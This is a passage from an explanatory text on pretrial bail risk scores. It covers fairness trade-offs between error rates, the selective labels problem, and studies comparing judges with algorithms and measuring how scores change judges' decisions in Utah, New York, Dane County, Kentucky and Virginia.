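The formula's result can also be found by counting. Suppose software with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 scores 600 people with a base rate of 50 percent. Of the 300 who would reoffend, it flags 70 percent, or 210. Those 210 are 60 percent of everyone flagged, so there are 350 flags, and 140 are mistakes. The 140 come from the 300 people who would not reoffend, so the false positive rate is about 47 percent.

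In a second group of 600 people, the base rate is 30 percent and everything else is the same. The software correctly flags 126 of the 180 reoffenders. Those are 60 percent of its 210 flags, so the other 84 are mistakes. Since 420 people would not have reoffended, the false positive rate is 20 percent. The software catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags are equally reliable, but people who would not have reoffended are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

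Equalizing the false positive rates shifts the difference to another measure. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 20 percent while keeping 60 percent of its flags correct, the software would have to miss 70 percent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 30 percent in the second group. If the software instead had a false positive rate of 20 percent and missed 30 percent of reoffenders in both groups, its flags would be correct 78 percent of the time in the first group and 60 percent in the second.

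The conflict would disappear if base rates were equal or if prediction were perfect, since the formula gives a false positive rate of zero when PPV is 1. Tools with an AUC of around 0.7 are far from perfect. Moving the cut-off doesn't remove the conflict either. Chouldechova found a large gap in error rates when she raised the cut-off from 4 to 7, and when ProPublica counted only the top category, it found that Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly rated high risk. At about the same time, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for the scores themselves, without any cut-off. They showed that a calibrated score cannot also have the same average for reoffenders in both groups and the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups.

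### Which measure should give way

Northpointe's side would have a flag mean the same thing for every race and let the error rates differ. A judge who hears "high risk" needs to know what it means without first looking at the defendant's race. The threshold formula also supports this position, because it has no term for group membership. A court that used a different cut-off for each race to equalize the false positive rates would have to release some people who were riskier than others it detained.

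The false positive rate is a flawed measure of unfair treatment because it depends on who else is in the group. Suppose a court applies one 20 percent risk threshold to everyone. A group in which many people have a 25 percent risk will have a higher false positive rate than a group in which most people have a 5 percent risk, even though the court treats any two people with the same risk the same way.

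ProPublica's side focuses on defendants who are jailed because of a flag but would not have reoffended. Among people who would not reoffend, Black defendants are about twice as likely as white ones to be flagged, and it is little consolation to those jailed that the flags are equally reliable on average for both groups. Chouldechova shows that when a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average difference between the groups equals that penalty multiplied by the difference in their flag rates. With ProPublica's rates and 30 extra days in jail for a flag, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average 6.4 days more than white ones.

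This side can also point out that arrests depend partly on what the police do. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups will pass Northpointe's test, but the scores the judge sees will still reflect that disparity.

Some researchers prefer a third standard, statistical parity, which requires the software to flag the same share of each group. It makes sense for hiring or college admissions, but Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. When the groups' base rates differ, a court could meet this standard only by flagging low-risk people in one group or overlooking high-risk people in the other.

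How much the gap matters depends on what happens to the people flagged, as it did for those whom Chicago's model ranked most likely to be shot. Chouldechova limits her analysis to penalties and points out that the federal courts use a similar score to decide who needs help and supervision after a conviction. A false positive does much less harm there than in a bail court. The best compromise is probably to keep a score that means the same thing for every race, because a judge can't use it otherwise, and to treat the unequal burden as a reason for a higher threshold or a milder response. A higher threshold reduces needless detention in both groups, though it can increase the ratio between their rates, as ProPublica's figures for the top category show.

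### When detention doesn't prevent the offence

All of this assumes that detention, or bail, works. Imai, Shin and colleagues question this. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if the court releases him without conditions, and it contains no information about what he will do under any other decision. Imai, Shin and colleagues sort defendants into four types according to what would happen under each decision, and call one type "hopeless".

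| Type | New arrest if released | New arrest if the judge sets cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

Defendants can be arrested after a bail order because many pay and go home, and others get out later. Bail might cause an arrest if, for example, a man who can't pay loses his job while he is in jail.

Two hypothetical groups of 100 defendants show why the types matter. In each group, 30 defendants would have a new arrest if released. The first group has 68 safe defendants, 25 preventable, 2 backlash and 5 hopeless, so cash bail for everyone would cut new arrests from 30 to 7. The second has 62 safe, 8 preventable, 8 backlash and 22 hopeless, so cash bail for everyone would leave new arrests at 30. A perfectly accurate risk score would be 30 percent for all 200 people, so a court with a threshold of 20 percent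 would set bail for all of them.

Suppose a new arrest counts as 4 units of harm and a needless bail order as 1. In the first group, release leads to 30 arrests, or 120 units. Bail leads to 7 arrests, or 28 units, plus 70 units for the people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. That totals 98, so bail is the better choice. In the second group, release again leads to 120 units, but bail leads to 190, because it adds 70 units without reducing arrests.

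Imai and colleagues propose, but do not build, "triage scores" that would estimate each defendant's chance of being each type. Their paper offers a way to compare decisions once someone has stated how bad each combination of decision and outcome is, and they apply this method to a trial in Utah.

### The Utah trial

The trial covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing or arguments from either side. The file held the charges, a one- or two-paragraph sworn statement from the arresting officer, and whatever the judge found in an online search of the defendant's record. For a randomly chosen half of defendants, it also held the PSA's scores and the recommendation. Each defendant stayed in the same half for any later arrests, but the analysis includes only first arrests and leaves out people with records from other states that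 Utah's software couldn't read.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Judges without the PSA | Judges with the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | Release | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release without cash bail | Cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Other | Release | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Other | Cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

The judges were much harsher than the recommendations. Without seeing the PSA, they set cash bail in 80 percent of the cases where the recommendation was release, and when they did see it, in 72 percent. The PSA raised the share of defendants released without cash bail from 18.3 to 23.6 percent. ("Release" here means the judge's decision. Some of these people stayed in jail on other charges or because immigration officers wanted them.)

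This doesn't show that the judges were wrong. The largest group in the table is the defendants for whom judges who had not seen the PSA set bail against its recommendation. Police arrested 14 percent of them again within two years. Some of the other 86 percent would have had no new arrest even without bail, so setting it was needless. Others would have been arrested again without bail, so it worked. The two kinds of defendant look the same in the records because neither has a new arrest.

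Imai and colleagues let the reader decide how much needless bail matters. They set the penalty for an arrest after release at 1, and vary the penalty for imposing bail and the "regret", an extra penalty for setting bail for someone who would have had no new arrest without it. In the simplest version of their set-up, where an arrest after bail carries no further penalty, algebra gives a threshold of (bail penalty + regret) / (1 + regret). Regret of 0.25 and no other penalty for bail gives 20 percent, the same as the four-to-one rule. If the bail penalty is 0.1, the threshold is 10 percent with no regret, and 18, 40 and 55 percent with the paper's other regret values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

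When needless bail is counted as a harm, the judges who saw the PSA tend to do better over a wider range of weights, mainly because they set bail less often. Their advantage stops growing as the weight on regret rises, because in the paper's full set-up a judge also regrets releasing someone whom bail would have kept out of trouble. For many combinations of weights, the trial's results don't show which group of judges did better.

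Counting arrests after bail changes the answer again. If such an arrest is as bad as any other, and regret is zero, bail is worthwhile only when it lowers the chance of an arrest by more than the harm of bail, measured as a share of the harm of an arrest. A defendant's starting risk then matters only as a limit on how much bail could lower it. For missed court dates, with a small amount of regret, the best policy that Imai and colleagues could find used substantially less cash bail as they assigned more harm to a court date missed after bail.

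Most of these estimates depend on the assumption that when two defendants have the same file, the reasons a judge sets bail for only one of them are unrelated to their chances of a new arrest. The researchers need this assumption because they can't observe a defendant's type, since a judge can't both set bail and not set it. The assumption is reasonable in Utah, because there was no hearing and the researchers obtained the files. But they had to use a language model to convert the officers' statements into numbers, and they can't prove that the numbers capture everything a judge noticed.

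Adding regret also changes less than it might seem to. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that when a judge has only two options, any penalty for regret can be rewritten as an ordinary loss or gain. For instance, penalizing needless bail is equivalent to rewarding each release that ends without an arrest. The new framework can express something different only when there are three or more options, such as release, low bail, high bail and detention, and the main Utah analysis combined the options into two. A county using the framework would still have to decide how many needless bail orders it would accept to prevent one arrest, which Imai and colleagues leave to decision-makers.

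## Comparing judges with algorithms when some outcomes stay hidden

After a county decides how many needless bail orders it would accept to prevent one arrest, it still has to find out whether its judges or its software would make fewer mistakes. This is difficult because when a court detains a defendant, no one can observe what he would have done if released.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome a forecast tries to predict, and the labels are selective because a judge's earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can see.

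### Ten defendants and four missing outcomes

Suppose a judge releases six of ten defendants and jails four. An algorithm would also jail four, but not the same four.

| Defendants | Judge | Algorithm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Release | Release | Came to court |
| 4 | Release | Release | Missed court |
| 5 | Release | Jail | Came to court |
| 6 | Release | Jail | Missed court |
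| 7, 8 | Jail | Release | Unknown |
| 9, 10 | Jail | Jail | Unknown |

Two of the six defendants the judge released missed court. The algorithm would have released defendants 1 to 4, one of whom missed court, and also 7 and 8, whom the judge jailed. We can't know whether 7 and 8 would have missed court, so the algorithm's total could be one, two or three, and it may be better or worse than the judge. Defendants 9 and 10 don't affect this comparison because the judge jailed them and the algorithm would have too.

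Counting defendants 7 and 8 as having come to court would give the algorithm credit for appearances that happened because they were in jail. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that a jailed defendant practically always comes to court. Software trained on such records would also learn that the kinds of people judges always lock up are safe to release.

Another shortcut is to assume, much as the Utah analysis did, that defendants 7 and 8 would have behaved like released defendants with the same file. This assumption fails if the judge jailed defendant 7 because of something outside the file, such as a threat he made to a witness. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* cautions that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

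Money bail complicates the comparison further. When a judge sets bail at $500, the defendant stays in jail, and his outcome stays hidden, only if he can't raise the money, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. Researchers have to choose whether to treat the bail order or the time in jail as the decision, and they don't all make the same choice.

The judge may also care about more than missed court dates. Perhaps she released defendant 6 because he looks after a sick child, though she knew he would probably miss a hearing. Perhaps she expected defendant 7 to come to court but detained him because she feared he would attack his wife. Both decisions count as mistakes if the only aim is to prevent missed court dates, but not by her own standards. A researcher who has only the court's attendance records can't tell whether a judge forecasts poorly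 or has other priorities.

### Lenient judges in New York

Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences in how often judges release people to recover some of the missing outcomes. In New York City, the judge a defendant gets depends largely on who is on duty, so over many cases each judge sees a similar mix of people.

Suppose two judges see 100 defendants each. The lenient one releases 90, and 15 of them miss court. The strict one releases 80, and 12 of them miss court. Researchers know how all 90 of the defendants the lenient judge released behaved, so they can have an algorithm pick the ten riskiest and calculate what would have happened if those ten had been jailed too. If five of the ten missed court, jailing them would have left 80 people released and ten missed dates, two fewer than under the strict judge,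 who also released 80.

This method lets the algorithm jail people whom the lenient judge released, but not release anyone she jailed, because nobody knows how that person would have behaved. To simulate a change for the whole city, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore estimated the outcomes of jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records, and used the differences between judges to check that this did not mislead them much. Their algorithm was a machine-learning model that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

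In one simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. Kleinberg and colleagues also reported reductions in every category of crime, including violence, and said the city could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. These findings partly answer the objection that judges have other aims.

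The gains are still simulated, and the simulations assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records and that the city would do exactly what the algorithm recommended. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses New York data to study a milder change, in which the strictest 90 percent of judges would have to match the release rate of the most lenient 10 percent but could still choose whom to release. Unlike three earlier approaches that it replicates, its method does not assume a particular formula for how misconduct changes with leniency.

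Ashesh Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, also studied New York judges, but his question can be answered with weaker assumptions. He looked for judges whose decisions couldn't be explained by accurate forecasts and any reasonable set of priorities. For example, a judge might regularly release one kind of defendant who often gets into trouble and jail another kind who seldom does. However much she dislikes crime or jail, she could do better by releasing more of the second kind and fewer of the first, unless she values the difference between the two kinds for its own sake. Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges make systematic prediction mistakes, which doesn't mean that the rest predict well.

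### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who could see a risk score. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's points-based tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and 54 percent of detention recommendations.

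For each judge, the researchers compared the share of released defendants who missed court or had a new arrest with the share expected if the tool had chosen whom to release at the same rate. If a judge released 85 percent of defendants, the benchmark was the 85 percent with the lowest scores. This keeps a judge's strictness from affecting the comparison. A strict judge who ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the tool will match the benchmark, and only a judge who ranks them differently can do better or worse.

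Calculating the benchmark requires estimating how often jailed defendants with low scores would have committed misconduct if released. Angelova and colleagues took all defendants below a given score and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100 percent. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the extension was short.

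The line reached a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for the whole caseload, while the defendants whom judges released had a rate of 15.9 percent. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that the other 17 percent would have had a rate of only about 9 percent if released. The judges as a group therefore seem to have jailed people who were safer than those they let go. But the 14.7 percent has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the rate for the jailed group could be anywhere from zero to about 20 percent, and that group may have been somewhat riskier.

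The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the tool's ranking would have at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. They also estimate that 69 percent did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants, with a standard error of 14 points. The working paper was not peer reviewed, but Angelova and colleagues give the same 90 and 10 percent in their abstract for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

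These results depend heavily on the differences between judges. Without those differences, the researchers could have said only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the tool, depending on whether all or none of the jailed defendants would have got into trouble. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool.

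They also checked whether the weaker judges had other aims. The law in that city let judges consider only the risk of misconduct, but judges may not have kept to it. The pattern held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial equality.

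### What the better judges noticed

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores. They also weighed the facts the tool uses, such as past arrests, in much the same way. They differed from the others in how they handled information the tool doesn't use.

The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted much. They were more likely to release people whom court staff had flagged for a particular danger, such as a threat to others, although those flags did predict trouble. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

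The weaker judges also let one defendant's case affect their decisions about others. After a hearing for a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

For defendants with the same score, the weaker judges also used money bail 9.9 percentage points more often. The better judges were more likely to order supervision, by 12.8 points, and conditions about drugs and alcohol, by 9.3 points. If supervision or treatment prevents some misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at predicting who is dangerous. Some of the better judges' advantage may therefore come from choosing a better response rather than from forecasting better.

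These judges would be hard to pick out in advance. Experience, sex, party and legal training did not predict performance. Former police officers were 25 points less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers tested eight traits, and one result that strong could easily appear by chance. Past performance is a better guide. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, results in the first and second halves of a judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64, after an adjustment for statistical noise. A court could in principle measure its judges and give the better ones more freedom, although Angelova and colleagues warn that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to use that way.

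### The Dane County trial

An experiment can deal with the missing outcomes without comparing judges. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from Dane County's trial of the PSA. As in the Utah trial, judges received the PSA in randomly selected cases. The recommendation was either a signature bond or cash bail. A draft of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of cases for each combination.

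| PSA's recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases without seeing it and in 75.5 percent after seeing it. The share of people who got cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2 to 25.6 percent, so the PSA seems to have affected who got cash bail more than how many did. Following every PSA recommendation would have meant cash bail for about 36 percent.

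More agreement with the recommendations is an improvement only if they are better than the decisions they replace. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. One is a signature bond followed by a new arrest, which appears in the records. The other, which can't be observed, is cash bail for a person who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond.

Random assignment solves the second problem because the unknown number cancels out. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and N of them would not be arrested if released on a signature bond. We don't know N, but it should be about the same in both groups because people were assigned at random. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these N people, so the other N − 600 get cash bail needlessly. With the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 620 of them, so N − 620 get cash bail needlessly. The PSA therefore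 prevented about 20 needless bail orders, whatever N is.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either kind of error or in the total, and they describe the estimates as fairly precise. The judge also did not clearly get better at choosing which recommendations to reject. The researchers then searched for the cases in which showing the PSA would help most, and found that the judge should see it only for people with the violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. Even that rule would prevent only about one error in every 100 cases.

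The method assumes that the defendant doesn't know whether the judge saw the PSA, since knowing could affect his behaviour, and that seeing the PSA in one case doesn't change how the judge decides the next. Researchers reduced the risk of this carryover by using only first arrests. But a judge who saw hundreds of these reports may have learned to apply the PSA's criteria even when the report was missing, which would make the cases with and without it look more alike than they should.

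### Testing an option that nobody tried

The PSA never decided a case alone in Dane County. But its recommendation follows from a fixed formula, so researchers know what it would have been in every case and can work out how far the PSA's errors could differ from the judge's.

The judge decided 943 cases without the PSA. In 659 of them the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation, so any errors there are the same for both and cancel out. In 195 cases the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge chose a signature bond, so the records show whether police arrested these people again. If police arrested 55 of them (an invented figure), the PSA correctly recommended cash bail for those 55 and needlessly recommended it for the other 140. In the remaining 89 cases the judge imposed cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, so the records don't show how these people would have behaved on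 a signature bond.

| If the PSA had decided alone | None of the 89 would have had a new arrest | All of the 89 would have had a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Needless bail orders | 140 − 89 = 51 more | 140 more |
| Signature bonds followed by a new arrest | 55 fewer | 89 − 55 = 34 more |
| All errors | 4 fewer | 174 more |

The true figures lie somewhere between the two columns. Following the PSA would certainly have led to more needless bail orders than the judge imposed, since the lowest possible figure is 51, but the total number of errors could have fallen slightly or risen a lot. The other half of the trial narrows the range, because the judge set cash bail against the PSA's recommendation less often there and so left fewer outcomes hidden.

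The published results are similar. When the outcome was a new arrest, the PSA alone would have produced significantly more needless cash bail than the judge did, both overall and separately among non-white defendants and among men. Its total number of errors was significantly higher only among non-white defendants. The difference in missed arrests was generally not significant.

Whether that makes the judge better depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was preferable when a needless bail order was at least 1.78 times as bad as a new arrest that bail might have prevented. Below that ratio the data didn't settle the question, and they didn't favour the PSA at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed offence is at least 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a ratio of no more than about 0.4. On those estimates,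 the trial doesn't show whether the judge or the PSA was better at preventing new arrests. The 2024 draft has a stronger result for violent arrests, with the judge preferable at ratios of 0.35 and above.

The researchers used the same method to test Llama 3, a language model Meta released in April 2024. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the defendant's age, charges and record, and asked for a 0 or a 1 with a reason. It would have ordered far more needless cash bail than the judge did in every group they examined, without significantly reducing the number of new arrests after a signature bond. But they gave it no examples of past cases, no figures for how often defendants get into trouble, and no definition of "too high" a risk, so its harshness may partly reflect the wording of the instructions. A newer model might also decide differently.

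Ben-Michael and colleagues call these findings an illustration of their method, not the trial's final result, because the data cover about 40 percent of the enrolled cases. They also count cash bail as the right decision for "hopeless" defendants, whom police would have arrested again with or without it.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Researchers concluded that algorithms beat most judges in New York and the mid-Atlantic city, but that a judge in Dane County did at least as well as the algorithm. Both conclusions may be right, because the studies compared different things.

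| Study | Algorithm | Who made the real decisions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues, New York | Machine-learning model built for the study | Judges without the model | Misconduct at the same jailing rate, or jailing at the same rate of misconduct |
| Angelova and colleagues, mid-Atlantic city | The city's points-based tool | Judges who saw its scores | Misconduct at the same release rate |
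| Ben-Michael and colleagues, Dane County | PSA with the county's rules for recommendations | Judge with and without the PSA | Needless cash bail plus new arrests after a signature bond |

How the comparison treats the threshold may matter most. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would be arrested again if released on a signature bond. A judge orders cash bail for 25 people, including 8 of the 20, which means 17 needless orders and 12 people missed, for 29 errors. A score with the county's cut-off flags 36 people, including 12 of the 20. Following it would mean 24 needless orders and 8 people missed, for 32 errors, so the judge does better on Dane County's test.

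Now suppose the score flags only its 25 riskiest people, to match the judge, and 10 of them are among the 20. The score makes 15 needless orders and misses 10 people, for 25 errors, so it does better than the judge on the test used in the mid-Atlantic city. Only the cut-off differs between the two comparisons. The score ranks people better than the judge does, but the county's cut-off is so strict that it cancels this advantage.

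The Dane County trial can't show whether this happened there. It does show that the recommendations were much harsher than the judge's decisions, which a county can fix by moving the cut-off without changing the PSA. To learn whether its software can rank defendants, a court should compare it with judges at equal release rates. Before following the software's current recommendations automatically, though, it should test them at the existing cut-off.

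The quality of the algorithm seems to matter less. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's tool with a machine-learning model like the one from New York, misconduct fell by only another 0.4 percentage points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90 to 95 percent. But a tool that a city develops and updates on its own defendants may rank them better than a national tool such as the PSA.

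The studies also treat bail differently. The Dane County study counts cash bail as a bail decision even if the defendant paid it the same afternoon. The mid-Atlantic study counts defendants who paid as released and those who couldn't pay as detained. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city could therefore look like poor forecasters partly because they misjudged what defendants could afford. Angelova and colleagues did find that the weaker judges performed particularly badly when they set money bail.

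Judges in the two places may also have had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city they generally decided from a written report, before a hearing of less than five minutes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges can use facts about a case that no algorithm sees, but can also be distracted by cues that mean little, such as a defendant's manner. A court's procedure affects how many of these facts and cues reach the judge.

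Finally, in the trial Ben-Michael and colleagues describe, the same judge decided cases with and without the PSA. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about one judge in ten can beat a score. If so, a trial with only one judge can't distinguish a weak tool from an unusually good judge.

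## How a score changes the decisions of judges and police officers

Seeing the PSA's recommendations changed the Dane County judge's decisions only slightly. Elsewhere, advice has changed decisions much more, and some police officers accept almost every result their software produces. These differences arise partly because a score can affect the person who receives it in several ways.

Suppose a judge is about to set money bail for a man when a court officer tells her that his risk is moderate. The label may inform her, because she had expected a higher risk. It may anchor her, pulling her own estimate towards it even if she has good reason to doubt it. It may shift blame, since she can point to it if she releases him and he commits a crime. If the rules recommend release unless she gives a reason against it, release becomes the default, the choice that takes the least effort.

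Researchers can sometimes tell these effects apart. A score informs a judge only if it adds something the judge didn't know, but it works as an anchor even when it is wrong. Concern about blame should matter more when the public is watching, and a default should matter more when people are busy.

The best field evidence for anchoring comes from a 2012 study, cited by Albright, in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl looked at recommended sentences that contained calculation errors. The errors carried no information about the offender, but they changed the sentences that judges imposed. Anchoring is not the only possible explanation, because a judge who doesn't know about an error may simply think she is following good advice.

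### Kentucky's judges and an added recommendation

In June 2011, a change in Kentucky law added a recommendation to the risk levels that judges could already hear. This change separates the effect of information from the other effects better than most cases do. Albright starts by working out what each explanation would predict.

In Albright's model, a judge suffers blame if she releases a defendant without money bail and he gets into trouble. If she sets money bail, and he pays it and gets into trouble anyway, nobody blames her, because her strictness looks justified. Let p be the chance that he gets into trouble after a lenient decision, and M the blame she would face. Let d be the chance that money bail keeps him in jail, and D the cost to her of having jailed him. She sets money bail when

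p × M > d × D

With invented values of 0.3 for p, 10 for M, 0.5 for d and 5 for D, the left side is 3 and the right side is 2.5, so she sets money bail. If a recommendation to release him protects her from blame and lowers M to 8, the left side falls to 2.4 and she releases him. Her forecast, p, is the same in both cases.

If recommendations matter only as forecasts, judges' decisions should have changed little in June 2011, because judges already had the forecasts. If recommendations reduce the blame judges face, lenient decisions should have become more common for defendants with low and moderate scores and stayed about as common for those with high scores.

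The second prediction fits the data better. Across about 131,000 cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got no money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent. There was no similar rise in high-risk cases. The 15-point rise overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required court officers to mention the risk level, which some had not been doing.

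Albright therefore looked at cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, defendants just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, since judges heard a milder label for them and fewer had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The extra 6.2 points should be the effect of the recommendation, unless more judges had also started hearing the label.

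Defendants just below and just above the line between low and moderate risk get the same recommendation and differ only in their label. The gap in lenient bail between them was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges were already using the label in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16 percent of defendants just above the line between moderate and high risk got lenient bail, so this effect amounts to the 30 to 40 percent increase that Albright reports.

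Decisions on either side of the line between "low" and "moderate" are also good evidence that scores inform judges, though crudely. Defendants with 5 points and 6 points are nearly the same, but judges treated them quite differently when the first were labeled "low" and the second "moderate."

A simpler test looked at defendants charged with a misdemeanor who had no risk factors, meaning no past convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. A judge can easily see without software that such a person is low risk, yet the share who got lenient bail rose from 66 percent to about 81 percent once the state recommended it.

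These results make it hard to argue that the recommendation worked by improving forecasts. They don't show that it worked by reducing blame, which nobody measured. The law also made lenient bail the default, and the small effort of giving a reason may have discouraged hurried judges from departing from it. Some judges may also have changed their decisions out of respect for the legislature's view. In another version of the abstract, Albright writes only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which covers effort as well as blame.

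The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Albright cites a report that New York City judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

### Bail judges before an election

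An election changes how much a mistake could harm a judge but provides no new information about the defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compares judges who faced re-election in competitive partisan races with judges who did not. According to an appendix, the sample covers 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019 and 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017.

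Just before the election, the judges facing voters became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards they returned to their usual practice. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did little to improve safety.

This fits the blame explanation well, because an opponent can easily advertise a judge's mistake in releasing someone whom the software had marked for detention. But all of these judges had the software's advice. A judge worried about voters might have detained more of the same defendants without it, because they had long records. The study shows that judges' own interests affect how closely their decisions match the advice, but not how much the advice itself contributed.

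### Virginia's sentencing scores

In Virginia, the score was new, and judges received it with the advice. The state had abolished parole in 1994 and wanted to free prison beds for violent offenders by diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation or shorter jail terms. From July 2002, court staff scored people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. If the score was low enough, they ticked a box on the front page of the sentencing worksheet to recommend "alternative punishment".

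In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation of diversion from jail or prison. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Even so, judges diverted only 44 percent of the people recommended for diversion, and they also diverted 16 percent of those who did not qualify.

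The tool did not reduce total punishment. Sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a warning, although the policy was meant only to make sentences more lenient. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, did not become noticeably harsher towards high-risk defendants when the state recommended leniency for everyone else, perhaps because they already knew who was high risk.

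Virginia used a separate tool for sex offenders that could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet sentences for rape became about 24 percent shorter after the state adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from criticism for lenient sentences. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge more than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. The score ranked offenders but did not estimate how likely any of them was to reoffend, so it gave judges little reason to think that sex offenders in general were less dangerous than they had believed.

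Among the nonviolent offenders, age was the biggest factor in judges' departures from the advice. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult added nine. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score and guideline sentence. If judges had always followed the advice, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it actually rose by 4.

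Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence because young people are less culpable, and a judge can hold that view while knowing that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend. This leniency should therefore not be counted as a forecasting mistake. But the tool's promised gains depended on locking up people with high scores, many of whom were young, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

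Other departures are harder to defend. Among defendants who did not qualify for diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white ones with similar scores and guideline sentences. Stevenson and Doleac also found that, under the judges whose sentences changed most at the cut-off, Black defendants' sentences became about 17 percent longer relative to white defendants' after the state adopted the tool. They found no change in the racial gap statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate one.

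The tool's influence faded quickly. The difference in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, had shrunk a year later, and was mostly too small to distinguish from zero after that. The share of low-risk defendants who got a diversion fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. The effect of the first training sessions may have worn off, or the judges may have tried the scores and found them useless. One judge said of the scores, "I also don't go to psychics", and in one survey 38 percent of Virginia's judges said that they relied primarily on their own experience.

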